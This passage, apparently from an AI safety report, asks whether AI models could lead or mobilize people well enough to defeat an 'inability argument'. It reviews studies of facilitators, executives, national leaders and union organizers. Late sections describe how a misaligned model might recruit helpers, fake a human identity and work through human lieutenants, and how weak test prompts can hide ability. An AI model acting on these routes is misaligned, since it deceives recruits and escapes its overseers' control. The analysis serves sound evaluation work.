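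GPT-4o was the better facilitator by most measures of the discussion. It drew out about two and a half more of the 30 possible facts than human facilitators, and in 61% of its groups every member contributed something new, compared with 47% under a human. Two-thirds of its messages addressed a particular member, compared with a quarter of the human facilitators' messages. But its groups made no better decisions. If they had added up the good and bad points that came out in discussion, 63% would have chosen the best city, but only 23% did.

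The facilitators could not overrule anyone, whereas the 249 leaders in the clue puzzles made the final decision themselves. A model with that authority might have closed much of the gap by adding up the points, but so might anyone else, since the same method would also have given the right answer in 60% of the groups that had no facilitator. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-4o would have done as a leader with the power to decide.

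Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, got a better result with GPT-5. Groups of three paid strangers had to choose the best of three job candidates. The model summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against early agreement, again without knowing the answer. Without the model, 15 of 46 groups agreed on the right candidate. With it, 26 of 46 groups did when it wrote to the whole group, and 26 of another 46 did when it wrote to each member privately. It is unclear how much of the improvement over the earlier result came from the newer model, how much from the smaller groups, and how much from the task, which was probably easier because the members' facts pointed to different candidates. The study had no human facilitators, so we can't tell from it whether GPT-5 does better or worse than an ordinary manager.

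Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave the same three hidden-profile tasks to groups of people and to groups made up entirely of GPT-4.1 agents. The table shows their results beside those of the two facilitation experiments. The tasks and scoring rules differ between studies, so only results from the same study are comparable.

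| Study | Group | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Alsobay and colleagues | People, no help | 31% |
| | People, one reminder to share | 21% |
| | People, untrained human facilitator | 30% |
| | People, GPT-4o facilitator | 23% |
| Córdova and colleagues | People, no help | 33% |
| | People, GPT-5 facilitator | 57% |
| Li and colleagues | People, no help | 39% |
| | GPT-4.1 agents, no help | 23% |

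Li and colleagues also tested 15 models on a larger set of 65 tasks. The groups averaged 30%, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67%. A single agent with all the facts averaged 81%, so the agents could mostly work out the answer but failed in groups because they did not get the facts from one another. All 15 models are now well behind the best current models.

The most useful result for an inability argument is that a small change in procedure raised GPT-4.1's score from 4% to 80% on a sample of 18 tasks. Li and colleagues told the agents to begin with two rounds in which each shared one or two facts and gave a reason why the current favorite might be wrong. A developer who had tested the model without those instructions would have measured an ability *m* of 4 points and missed a further *u* of 76, so a safety margin based on that test would have had to be at least 76 points.

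AI agents can also match people's scores while behaving differently. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) compares people and AI agents in a game where group members adjust their choices in response to feedback. Human groups settled into stable roles, while AI agents overreacted to the feedback and kept switching. Their coordination differed even when their scores were equal, so AI agents that match people in a short test may not match them over a long project.

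Some experiments on AI managers test how people react to a manager described as AI, not how well a model manages. In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), participants believed that an AI manager was choosing the best player for a cash reward, but the researchers chose the winner at random. Reactions matter because followers have to accept a leader, but so far the evidence on them is mixed. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review, describes a Mechanical Turk experiment that found no significant difference between AI and human management in workers' performance, motivation or willingness to continue. It also describes five studies in which people felt they had lower status under an algorithmic manager, including one based on GPT-3.

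Longer projects are harder for models to manage than a ten-minute chat. Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025), in *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, had GPT-5 manage 20 simulated projects, in which it had to break up the work, assign it to human and AI workers and keep track of progress. It struggled to reach the goals, respect the constraints and finish quickly all at once. (Companies have since tried AI agents as managers of real employees, which is a different kind of evidence.)

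None of these experiments gave a model the job that the 249 leaders had, which was to lead human followers and make the final decision. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run because the puzzles and human scores already exist and the followers already communicate by text.

### The median manager as an anchor

Suppose a developer did run it and set the danger threshold at the median manager, so that a model counted as able to mobilize people once it led as well as that manager. The threshold would be stable, because a median barely moves when a sample happens to include a few very good or very bad leaders. The tests are also cheap, and the base-rate argument is strongest for a group this large.

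The method is also limited because it measures leaders only against one another. The average leader has an effect of about zero by construction, so a model that matches the average also scores about zero, and that score doesn't show how much an average leader can get done. In the clue puzzles, an average leader probably solved around 30% of the problems, midway between good and bad leaders. No one knows how to convert that percentage into a number of people and a number of months.

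The laboratory managers at Essex were students with an average of two and a half years' work experience, and they managed for only an afternoon. The grocery managers and the service company's bosses managed people for a living, but it would be hard to test a model the way they were tested. In practice, then, "the median manager" would mean the median person who signs up for an experiment. If professionals lead better than that, the threshold is cautious, because a model would reach it before matching them.

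The main objection is that, in all these studies, somebody else had recruited the followers, was paying them and had told them who was in charge. The grocery managers did not usually hire or fire anyone. The tests measure directing and some planning, but not recruiting, and only the service company's data on workers who left has much to do with retention.

A model that passed would have shown that it can direct people who have agreed to be directed, which is enough for some harms. A model with money could hire strangers, who would then be in much the same position as the followers in the laboratory, and a malicious user could supply an existing group. A pass would therefore cast doubt on the inability argument for any harm that a paid crew could carry out in a few days without knowing what the work was for. It would be much weaker evidence that the model could keep unpaid strangers committed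 to a plan for a year, because nothing in the test gave the followers a reason to refuse or leave.

A model might also pass for reasons that have little to do with people skills. It can read three conversations at once and seldom makes mistakes in elimination puzzles, so it could beat the median manager while asking poor questions. Those strengths still count toward a danger threshold, but they would do little to get a stranger to turn up when it is inconvenient. A model's pass is therefore weaker evidence that it can mobilize people than the same score from a person.

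Failing looks more informative, because directing three willing, paid people is about as easy as leadership gets. A model that cannot get clues out of them would presumably struggle to direct three hundred. But the jump from 4% to 80% suggests that better instructions might turn a failure into a pass. Some plans also need little directing, because each recruit has a separate errand and the leader never has to combine what they know. And a model that is good at recruiting but poor at directing could recruit a competent human manager to direct the others. A failure therefore supports an inability argument only for plans that need close direction, and only if a separate test shows that the model could not recruit someone to provide it.

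## Chief executives and national leaders as the reference group

A developer could instead compare its model with the people who run large companies and countries. These leaders direct thousands of people and keep them working together for years, which no manager in a laboratory experiment has to do. But the comparison is useful only if researchers can tell how much of an organization's success is due to its leader.

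Researchers cannot use the random-assignment method with chief executives and national leaders, because no board or electorate will let them choose its leader at random. They have instead had to study leaders who changed jobs, fell ill or died.

### Executives who move, fall ill or die

Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, followed just over 500 top managers who had worked at two or more large American firms for at least three years each. They estimated the normal results of about 600 firms from each firm's own average, its size and the year, then tested whether the remaining variation followed managers from one employer to the next. For return on assets (profit as a percentage of what the firm owns), one of their measures, adding the managers to the statistical model raised the share of variation it explained by more than five percentage points. Return on assets was about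 three percentage points higher than expected under a manager in the top quarter and about three points lower under one in the bottom quarter.

Managers also seemed to take their habits with them. If a manager's first firm had borrowed more than expected, the second tended to do so too, and the change came after the manager arrived, not in the three years before. But a firm that already wants to buy its rivals may hire someone known for acquisitions, so Bertrand and Schoar did not claim to measure managers' causal effect on their firms.

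Later researchers had trouble replicating this result. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial “style”*, repeated the analysis and found generally weaker effects. They then randomly assigned managers in the data to firms where they had never worked, and these invented careers explained the firms' behavior about as well as the real ones. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, found no unusually large policy changes after chief executives left for reasons unrelated to the firm's situation. Large changes did follow other departures, perhaps because boards replace executives when they want a change of direction.

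Comparing a firm's performance when its chief executive is ill and when they are well avoids the problem of who hires whom, because the firm and the executive stay the same. In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) matched hospital records to 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012. When a chief executive spent ten days in hospital, operating profitability fell by half a percentage point, or 5.8% of its average. The effect was about half as large for other senior managers. Poor performance might have made the executives ill, so the researchers separately examined illnesses unrelated to stress and the deadliest diseases, for which people are unlikely to delay treatment. They found similar effects.

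According to INSEAD (2020), the business school where Bennedsen teaches, these were small and medium-sized firms, and the loss was larger in family firms and firms without a board. The study is good evidence that a firm needs its chief executive at work, but it doesn't show how much better an outstanding executive is than a mediocre one.

A death comes closer to that comparison, because one executive replaces another at a time the board did not choose. In *Good and Bad CEOs*, Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2026) identified 449 chief executives of listed American companies who died between 1980 and 2012, 152 of them suddenly. After a sudden death, the share price fell by about 1% on average over four days, which could be due to chance. But in a tenth of cases it fell by at least 13%, and in another tenth it rose by at least 11%. The price fell by 5.9% on average after the death of a founder under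 59 and rose by 7.0% after the death of a founder over 65.

Investors seem to have judged correctly. Over the next three years, firms whose share-price reactions were in the worst third failed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar firms, and those in the best third failed 5.7 points less often. So executives matter in many firms, but holding the job is poor evidence of being good at it. If a model leads worse than "a chief executive", that executive might be someone whose shareholders expected almost any replacement to do better.

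### What executives do with their time

In *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* (2020), Bandiera, Prat and colleagues studied 1,114 chief executives of manufacturing firms in six countries. Interviewers phoned each executive or their assistant every day for a week and recorded 42,233 activities. The executives spent about 70% of their time with other people. An algorithm placed each executive on a scale between two patterns of behavior. "Managers" visited factories and met people one at a time, while "leaders" held larger meetings with other senior executives and people from several departments.

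Firms whose executive was one standard deviation closer to the "leader" end had about 7% more sales, after adjustment for labor and capital. A firm's earlier performance did not predict which kind of executive it would hire. After a firm hired a "leader", its productivity rose gradually, and the difference took three years to appear.

"Leaders" were not better everywhere. Bandiera and colleagues' estimates best fit the idea that some firms need one kind of executive, others need the other kind, and 17% of firms have the wrong kind. If so, there is no single level of executive skill to compare a model against, because the same person could be excellent at one firm and poor at another. A model could easily copy a "leader's" calendar, but the researchers warn that an executive who copied one without the right personal qualities might do worse than before.

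### National leaders who die in office

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, applied the same idea to countries. They found 57 national leaders since 1945 who had died in office of natural causes or in accidents, leaving out assassinations because conditions in the country may provoke them. They compared economic growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after. In China, for example, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards.

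A successor may be better or worse, so the average change was close to zero. Jones and Olken therefore tested whether growth changed by more than usual, in either direction. Let *σ* be the SD of a country's growth from year to year, *T* the number of years on each side of the death, and *θ* the effect on growth of a leader 1 SD better than average. If successive leaders are unrelated in quality, the variance of the change in average growth is

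2*σ*²/*T* + 2*θ*².

If leaders made no difference, it would be only 2*σ*²/*T*. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the ratio

*J* = 1 + *Tθ*²/*σ*².

Jones and Olken found a *J* of 1.312, meaning that the variance of changes in growth was 31% higher than usual when a leader died in office. If annual growth has a standard deviation *σ* of about 6 percentage points, and growth is averaged over *T* = 5 years before and after each death, then *θ*, the standard deviation of leaders' effects, is √(0.312 × 36 / 5). This is about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, a very large effect for one person. The estimate was 2.1 points for autocrats, while leaders of democracies had no detectable effect.

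Among autocrats, the effect was strongest where there were no political parties or legislature to constrain them. The estimate therefore reflects both how good leaders are and how much power they have. Growth is also only distantly related to the harms that concern a developer. War is more relevant, and Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars after a leader died, but they could have missed a real effect because wars are rare.

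### How much is luck

Management researchers have argued for decades about what share of company performance to credit to chief executives. They usually take the yearly profits of many firms, remove the effects of the year, the industry and the firm, and then fit a number for each executive. They credit executives with the extra variation these numbers account for. Most estimates are around 15%.

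In 2014 the management researcher Markus Fitza pointed out that statistical estimates of executives' effect on profits would be above zero even if executives did nothing, because an executive who serves for three years gets the credit or blame for three years of luck. In his analysis, executives appeared to account for 17.7% of the variation in profits. When he replaced the profits with random numbers, they still appeared to account for 13.3%. By this reckoning, only about 4–5 percentage points of the executive effect were distinguishable from chance.

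Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger than Chance*, repeated the exercise with 3,627 executives at 1,399 firms, excluding those who had served only one year. The size of the false effect follows from their sample. The firm averages already use one number per firm, so the executives add 3,627 − 1,399 = 2,228 more. The data contain 20,348 yearly results, and in random data each added number explains on average about 1/20,348 of the variation. The executives should therefore appear to explain 2,228 / 20,348, or about 11%, which is what Quigley and Graffin found.

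They argued that better statistics would solve the problem. An adjusted measure subtracts what extra variables would explain by chance, and a multilevel model accounts for the grouping of executives within firms and firms within industries. With either method, the effect disappeared from the random data but not from the real data.

| Method | Executive effect, real profits | Executive effect, random numbers |
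|---|---|---|
| Usual method, Fitza's sample | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Usual method, Quigley and Graffin's sample | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| Adjusted measure | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the executive effect is almost indistinguishable from luck whichever method one uses. One reason to take this seriously is that the random numbers were new every year, whereas real luck can last. A rival's bankruptcy, for example, can help a firm for several years, and whoever is in charge gets the credit.

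*Leadership or luck?* (Berry and Fowler, 2021) allows for lasting luck by keeping each firm's results in their real order and shuffling the order of its executives, without changing how long each one served. If executives matter, their real order should fit the results better than the shuffled ones. For return on assets, the real order accounted for 13.6% of the variation and the shuffled orders for 14.7% on average. Of nine outcomes, only cash holdings showed a statistically significant effect. For national leaders, the real order fit better than 997 of the 1,000 shuffled orders, and the implied effect on growth was again about 1.5 points.

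The dispute continues partly because the answer depends heavily on the method. *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance* (Hambrick and Quigley, 2014) found a much larger effect than usual by changing how it accounted for each executive's circumstances. Boards may hire people who are about equally good, so Berry and Fowler's result does not show that executives are useless. That would fit the Danish study, because a firm can suffer badly without a chief executive even if several candidates would do the job equally well. But an elite baseline depends on telling good executives from average ones, and company results are poor evidence for that.

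It is harder still to tell whether a particular leader is good. Berry and Fowler found clear evidence that coaches affect results in American professional football. Yet when they simulated leagues in which all coaches were equally good, some coach matched the best first season in the sport's history in 62% of the simulations. After four seasons, they could not distinguish any real coach from an average one. They could distinguish Bill Belichick after 17 seasons, because only five of 10,000 simulated leagues produced a record as good as his.

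Luck also makes it hard to measure how much national leaders contribute to growth. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, found that few leaders had a statistically significant effect on growth, and that autocrats were no more likely to have one than democratic leaders. They call average growth during a leader's time in office "largely useless" as a measure of that leader's contribution. By Jones and Olken's figures, luck gives a five-year growth average an SD of 6/√5, or about 2.7 points, compared with 1.5 points for differences between leaders. Averaging would take 16 years to reduce the SD from luck to 1.5 points, even if each year's luck were independent of the last.

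### The case for and against an elite threshold

An elite threshold makes sense for a harm that only an exceptional leader could organize. Suppose a plan requires three hundred people to keep a secret for a year. Most managers could not hold such a group together, and neither could many models that match the median manager. A threshold at the median would still prevent a developer from making an inability argument for those models. Models will also probably match the median manager well before they match the best executives, so an elite threshold would let a developer rely on an inability argument for longer.

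The higher threshold is convenient for the developer, but it is justified only if the harm requires leadership as good as that of chief executives or national leaders. The base-rate argument does not justify it. National leaders have organized some of the worst mass killings in history, so their record gives little reassurance about a model nearly as capable.

New chief executives also inherit most of what they work with, including staff, customers, a payroll and the right to give orders. Studies of leaders' deaths and job changes compare one leader with another in an existing organization, so they don't measure what the organization could do under either one. They also don't measure what a leader can build without followers, money or an official position, as a model acting in secret might have to. A company can give a model some of an executive's advantages, as Anthropic did with the AI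 "CEO" of its small shop, but the results then depend partly on formal authority.

Luck also affects who joins the elite. If 1,000 equally good managers each have an even chance of a good year, then after five years about 31 of them will have had only good years, and a board looking for a star might well choose one of those. Real boards consider more than results, but they can't remove the luck from a record only a few years long. A threshold based on the records of successful executives would therefore probably overstate how well they lead, and a model could match their real skill and still appear to fall short.

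### Could anyone check the claim?

To check that a model is "below the level of a top executive", testers would first have to measure that level. Using real company results would take too long, because new executives need about three years to make a difference and developers now release new models every few months. Simulated companies would be quicker, but as with the laboratory teams, only a model could run enough of them to average out luck, so testers would have a precise score for the model and almost nothing to compare it with.

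They could instead give executives a short test, such as the clue puzzles used with ordinary leaders. Getting a representative group would be difficult, since only 17% of the firms that Bandiera and colleagues approached took part in a week of daily telephone calls. A developer might still persuade thirty chief executives to give up an afternoon, and could then report that its model did worse than they did at getting clues out of strangers. Anyone could check that claim by repeating the test. But the test would not measure the ability to hold thousands of people together for years, which is the reason for choosing executives. It is also unclear whether chief executives are any better at these puzzles than shift supervisors.

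Nobody can currently check the claim that a model is below the level of a top executive, in the ordinary sense of that term, because "top executive" does not give testers a danger threshold to compare with a measured score. A panel of experts could suggest a number, but they would have to base it largely on careers in which skill and luck are hard to separate. If a model led better than a group of successful executives in a long and realistic test, that would be a strong reason to abandon the inability argument. A model that did worse could still be good enough to organize a smaller group.

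## Organizers of unions and political movements as the reference group

A factory worker trying to form a union can't pay people or order them to help. Anyone the worker approaches can refuse, and those who agree may lose their jobs. A misaligned model recruiting human help would start from a similar position, since it could hardly ask its developer for resources. Organizers are therefore a closer comparison than managers or chief executives for an inability argument, which has to show that a model could not lead people well enough to be dangerous.

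Their followers also give up evenings, wages or safety for a benefit that may never come, and that they would often share even if they did not take part. Anyone who knowingly helped a model do serious harm would risk much more than their free time, so the most relevant evidence is about how much organizers can get people to give up.

### Mobilizing and organizing

The political scientist Hahrie Han, in *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), divides organizers' work into mobilizing and organizing. Mobilizing gets as many people as possible to do something small, such as signing a petition or coming to a rally, by making it easy. Organizing involves fewer people but turns some of them into leaders, who take responsibility for part of the work and recruit others. Han compared strong and weak local branches of American volunteer associations and found that the strong ones did both.

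In the riverbank clean-up, sending an email that brings out forty people on one Saturday is mobilizing. Organizing means asking one of them to take charge of the next stretch of bank and showing that person how to find their own volunteers. This takes longer, but the clean-up can then go ahead when the first organizer is ill.

An inability argument has to cover both mobilizing and organizing, because either can get people to act together. Mobilizing would be enough for a harm that needs many people to do one small thing each. Organizing matters more for long or difficult plans. It also makes detection less useful, since shutting down the model might not stop a group that had human leaders.

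### Union leaders in Myanmar

*Leaders in Social Movements* (Boudreau, Macchiavello and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with garment workers in Myanmar during a real campaign. The country's largest union confederation was preparing for national minimum wage talks planned for May 2020. It invited workers from 17 factories to discuss the minimum wage on a Sunday, the only day most of them had off. The researchers focused on "line leaders", who recruit members and carry information between workers and elected union officers. The factories had about one line leader for every 22 union members.

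Line leaders are not paid for their union work. When surveyed, 41% of them said they had suffered disadvantages at work because of it, as did 71% of union presidents. Line leaders were more extroverted, conscientious, persistent and altruistic than other workers, but they did no better on a reasoning test, so a developer who measured only reasoning could not have distinguished them from their coworkers.

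In the first experiment, 202 groups of five or six people discussed the minimum wage for half an hour. Some groups included a line leader from the workers' own factory, some included one from a different factory, and the rest had none. The researchers did not introduce the leaders or tell them what to do. Afterward, the average gap between workers' views and the union's preferred wage was 22% smaller in groups with a leader than in groups without one. The leaders did not draw people toward their group's middle view or change what workers expected the talks to achieve.

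Leaders from another factory, whom most of the workers had never met, narrowed the gap by about 18%, compared with 25% for leaders from the same factory. Chance could account for this difference, and the outsiders' effect was not statistically significant by itself. In the transcripts, leaders identified themselves as union leaders in only five of 105 groups. They seem to have influenced the groups mainly by supplying information and speaking early. Leaders made up about a fifth of the members, but in 37% of the groups with usable records, a leader was the first to mention the wage that the group wrote down.

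A model could do much of this, since it takes facts, timing and a reasonable manner but doesn't require an official title. However, the outsiders were still garment workers sitting in the same room, and the half-hour discussion of the workers' own wages changed opinions, but nobody was asked to do anything.

### What each worker expects of the others

In the second experiment, unlike the first, the researchers asked workers after lunch to give up the rest of their Sunday for a survey of living costs, which the union wanted for the wage talks. They also promised the union's training center 8,000 kyat (about $5.60) for every discussion group whose members all stayed.

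This rule made each worker's decision depend on the others. Suppose a group has five members and each of the other four stays with probability *q*, independently. The fifth worker's choice affects the donation only if all four stay, and the chance of that is *q*⁴. If *q* is one-third, roughly the share who stayed when they heard nothing about a leader, the chance is about 1%. If *q* is 0.9, it is 66%. A worker who expects the others to go home has little reason to stay for the sake of the donation, and one who expects them to stay has a good reason. Either expectation can make itself come true, so the same five people might all stay or all leave. (The survey was also useful in itself, so even a pessimist had some reason to stay.)

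A leader may be able to raise turnout at protests and strikes by inspiring people, assuring each of them that the others are coming, or noticing who stays away. Boudreau and colleagues tried to separate these effects by varying what workers heard.

| What the researchers varied | Change in the share who stayed |
|---|---|
| A leader, not a researcher, gave the invitation | No detectable effect |
| The worker heard that a leader was inviting all but one of the group, not just one member | 12 percentage points higher |
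| The worker heard that a leader would see who stayed | 4 points higher |

The 12-point difference is an increase of 36%, and it supports the idea that leaders work by changing what people expect of one another. Among workers whose own invitation also came from a leader, the difference was 22 points. But the evidence is weak, because the pandemic ended the fieldwork after 17 of the planned 28 unions, and a 12-point difference would turn up about 15% of the time even if the message about the other invitations had no effect. The result for personal invitations is also weaker evidence against the leaders' influence than it seems, because they had to read the same script as the researchers, which left them little room to inspire anyone.

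Expecting a high turnout can also discourage people from joining. Boudreau and colleagues cite a field experiment on Hong Kong's democracy movement in which people treated other protesters as substitutes for themselves and were less inclined to turn out if they thought many others would. An organizer therefore has to know whether telling people that everyone is coming will raise turnout or lower it.

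A model can send everyone in a group a message that everyone else has agreed, at almost no cost. The message helps only if each person believes it and believes that the others do too. The Myanmar workers had reason to believe both, because their unions had existed for over two years on average and 42% of the workers in their factories were union members. A stranger on the internet would first have to earn the same confidence.

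### Refugees who recruited an army

*Leadership and Social Movements* (Dippel and Heblich, 2018) studies people who risked their lives, a much greater sacrifice than the afternoon the Myanmar workers gave up. After the German revolutions of 1848–49 failed, the authorities drove many of the leaders into exile, and several hundred of these "Forty-Eighters" settled in the United States. When the Civil War began in 1861, they campaigned for volunteers to fight for the North. A private in the Union Army earned about $13 a month, less than a farmhand, so few men can have joined for the money.

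Dippel and Heblich compared 54 towns where Forty-Eighters settled with 207 towns in the same states that were similar in size, location and German population. Enlistment was two-thirds higher in the Forty-Eighters' towns, or about eight extra recruits per hundred adult men.

The refugees may have chosen towns where people already hated slavery, so the researchers made a second estimate using the refugees' voyages. Most Forty-Eighters had left in a hurry, with no destination in mind, and spent six to ten weeks at sea with passengers who had one. Of those whose ships the researchers could trace, 46% ended up in a town that a shipmate had named as their destination on arrival. A refugee's shipmates were largely a matter of luck, so their plans affected where Forty-Eighters settled for reasons unconnected with slavery. The second estimate, based only on this variation, was about as large as the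 first. Other German immigrants who arrived in the same years had no such effect on enlistment.

The refugees founded newspapers and joined Turner societies, which were gymnastics clubs with radical politics. The newspapers and clubs together seem to account for about a quarter of the effect. Enlistment in a town rose by about 60% in the two weeks after a Forty-Eighter gave a speech or held a rally there, and by about 50% after a Forty-Eighter enlisted. In both cases it then returned to normal. These short-term figures are less certain, since a speaker may well choose a week when the town is already excited.

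The study also has a rare measurement of how well leaders hold a group together in danger. The desertion rate was 25% lower in companies with a Forty-Eighter as captain, after adjustment for rank, ancestry and year of enlistment. A captain's formal authority may explain part of this, but the rate was also 11% lower when the Forty-Eighter was a private or held a junior rank.

These numbers don't measure the effect of a typical organizer, because the Forty-Eighters had already led a revolution and historians had found enough about them to write their biographies. They had lost that revolution, and in their first years in America they mostly kept out of politics and earned a living, until the Kansas-Nebraska Act of 1854 reopened the national quarrel over slavery. Many of them then succeeded in Illinois with much the same convictions they had held when they failed in Germany. A test of their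 leadership ability in 1850 would have had trouble accounting for both results.

### Hitler's speeches

A model could easily help a movement leader with public speaking. Hitler's speeches are the best-known example of public speaking's supposed power. Between March 1927 and March 1933 he made 455 public appearances, to a total audience of at least 4.5 million. The Nazi vote grew from under 3% in 1928 to over 37% in July 1932.

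Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, tested whether Hitler's speeches had won votes for the Nazi Party. They paired each county within ten kilometers of an appearance with a county farther away that had been about equally likely to get a visit, judging by electorate size, distance from an airfield, earlier visits and several other factors. They then compared how much the Nazi vote had changed in each since the previous election. Most of the differences were less than one percent of eligible voters, and hardly any were distinguishable from chance.

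The exception was the presidential runoff of April 1932. President Hindenburg had limited the campaign to six days by decree and did not campaign himself, while Hitler flew around the country and made 21 appearances. Hitler lost, but IFLScience's *Hitler's Inflammatory Campaign Speeches Weren't The Deciding Factor In Nazi Party Rise* puts the gain from his appearances at one to two percentage points in the places he visited.

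Selb and Munzert's method can detect only what a speech added locally to everything else the party was doing. If Hitler's leadership raised the Nazi vote equally everywhere, by holding the party together or attracting money, comparing counties would miss it. They think the mystique of demagogues distracts from the conditions that let them win, such as mass unemployment, weak institutions and voters who had given up on the established parties.

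The Forty-Eighters' speeches look much more effective than Hitler's, though enlisting and voting are too different to compare directly. One possible reason is that Hitler visited for an evening, while the Forty-Eighters lived in their towns, edited the newspaper and knew the members of the gymnastics club. If so, a model that can write a stirring speech is less worrying than one that can maintain relationships with several hundred acquaintances for years.

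### Most attempts get nowhere

Studies of famous movements leave out the movements that nobody joined, but petition websites record the failures too. In *Modeling the rise in Internet-based petitions*, Yasseri, Hale and Margetts (2013) checked the British government's petition site every hour for 18 months and followed 19,789 petitions with 7.3 million signatures in total. The average petition had 369 signatures, but half had only one, presumably from the person who wrote it.

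| Signatures | Share of petitions that reached it |
|---|---|
| 500 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 4% |
| 10,000 (official response) | 0.7% |
| 100,000 (possible debate in Parliament) | 0.1% |

Signatures were spread about as unevenly across petitions on an earlier government site. Only 6% of its petitions passed 500 signatures, according to *Petition Growth and Success Rates on the UK No. 10 Downing Street* (2013).

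Yasseri and colleagues explain the inequality with a model of how petitions spread. Let *N*(*t*) be the number of signatures after *t* hours, *μ* the appeal of the particular petition, and *r*(*t*) the attention that petitions of that age get on the site as a whole. Each signature brings in new ones, so

*N*(*t* + 1) = *N*(*t*)(1 + *μr*(*t*)).

Attention falls so quickly that a petition's outcome is nearly settled after a day. If it starts with one signature, and *R* is the sum of *r*(*t*) over its life, it ends with about *e*^(*μR*) signatures. Doubling the appeal *μ* squares this number, so modest differences in appeal can produce very large differences in outcome. A petition with twice the appeal of one that gets 100 signatures would get 10,000. Appeal here includes anything that makes a petition spread, such as that morning's news, as well as the writer's skill.

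News can greatly affect how many people sign a petition. Vidgen and Yasseri (2019), in *What, When and Where of petitions submitted to the UK Government*, found that ten of the 10,950 petitions from 2015–17 received 30% of all signatures. The largest, with 4.15 million, called for rules that would trigger a second referendum on leaving the European Union. Its creator posted it a month before the first referendum, but it began gaining signatures rapidly only when the result came in. The subject of a petition made little difference to its chances of reaching 10,000 signatures, which ranged from 3% to 6% depending on the issue.

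A danger threshold set at the median petitioner's result would be one signature, which any model that can fill in a web form would reach. The median is also almost no help in predicting who will get 100,000 signatures, and a model that can try repeatedly needs only one of those rare successes.

Moving the threshold to the top 0.1% creates a different problem because success is so rare that testing for it takes thousands of attempts. Suppose testers let a model launch 100 petitions and none reaches 100,000 signatures. A model with a 3% chance of success each time, thirty times the human rate, would still fail all 100 times in about one test out of twenty. To show with the same confidence that the model succeeds no more often than people do, the testers would need about 3,000 failures in a row. They might be able to launch that many petitions, but they couldn't run 3,000 attempts to start a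 union.

Signing a petition is also one of the smallest things a person can do for a cause. When followers have to give up more, success may be spread either more evenly or less evenly. To find out, researchers would need a list of the unions that never got past a first meeting, and nobody keeps one.

### How far organizers can stand in for a model

Organizers' success depends heavily on conditions they did not create. The Myanmar leaders had a wage negotiation and an existing union, and the Forty-Eighters had a war and large German communities. A laboratory test would give a model none of these, so a poor result might only show that the volunteers had no grievance. Outside the laboratory, a model could look for people who already had one, and many copies could watch many groups and act when conditions were favorable.

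But a grievance also limits what followers will do. Workers who join a campaign for higher pay will stay late to fill in a survey about living costs because they can see that it helps the campaign. They would probably leave if the organizer asked for help with something unrelated and frightening. A model that used an existing cause to recruit people would have to keep its requests within that cause, or make each person's task appear to serve it.

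The lack of people who failed is a more serious problem for a developer who wants to set a threshold. The Myanmar study covered only factories that already had a union, so its sample leaves out everyone who tried to start one and gave up. The list of Forty-Eighters leaves out the obscure ones. Baselines drawn from such people, like those drawn from successful executives, are probably too high.

A model also lacks some of what makes people trust an organizer. Shared identity seems to help. In *Leadership and Social Norms*, an early summary of the research on the Forty-Eighters, Dippel reports that they had their largest effect on German Americans and a smaller one on everyone else. Personal risk may help too, and a model can't be fired or killed in the way an organizer can. An organizer who could be fired for holding a meeting has shown that the cause matters to them, and a Forty-Eighter who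 enlisted was asking others to do only what he had done himself.

None of the studies isolates how much a leader's influence depends on making sacrifices or sharing the danger. Enlistment rose at least as much after the refugees gave speeches as after they enlisted themselves, which suggests that sharing the danger was not essential, although the audience may have known that the speaker had already risked prison in Germany. In Myanmar, leaders from other factories seemed to influence workers somewhat, even though the workers did not know them or what they had sacrificed. Lacking a body and a personal history is therefore a real handicap for a model, but its size is too uncertain for a developer to subtract a fixed amount from the model's measured ability.

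### Concealment and human lieutenants

A model may also be able to avoid the handicap, for example by concealing that it is an AI. People can't easily tell from written messages alone whether an organizer is a person, and a model could invent a job in the same trade, a similar childhood and a history of sacrifice. This should work best when the request is small and followers never expect to meet the leader. It gets harder as the commitment grows, because people about to risk their jobs tend to want to see who is asking. Followers may also discover the lie during a long campaign, which would give them a reason to leave and something to report.

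The other way is to work through human lieutenants: a model could win over a handful of people, who then recruit and lead the rest. These lieutenants can attend meetings, share their followers' background and take visible risks. They don't need to hide that an AI system advises them, since many people get advice from one. Human organizers already delegate like this. The union presidents in Myanmar relied on line leaders to reach the workers, and organizing in Han's sense consists largely of finding and training such people.

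Lieutenants would have to be good organizers themselves, and such people are scarce and usually busy with causes of their own. Their followers would be loyal to them and not to the model, so a lieutenant who changed sides could take the whole group along. Each lieutenant who knew the real aim might also go to the police. Still, the model would only need to win and keep the trust of a few people, which is much easier than leading everyone directly.

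A low score may understate a model's ability to organize people. Research ethics normally requires testers to tell volunteers that the organizer is an AI model, and a simple test would have the model contact every volunteer itself. A model that performs poorly under those conditions might do better if it used a false name or had the help of three capable allies. The developer would have to count that difference as part of *u*, the ability that the test failed to bring out, and no experiment described here gives an estimate of its size.

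## Span of control and influence on many people at once

One person can personally direct only a few others, and that number is called the leader's span of control. This is why most large organizations have intermediate leaders, like the line leaders in Myanmar's unions. A model can run as many copies at once, so it may not have the same limit. In that case, a model whose copies each lead no better than a shift supervisor might still lead thousands of people.

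### Why human leaders direct few people

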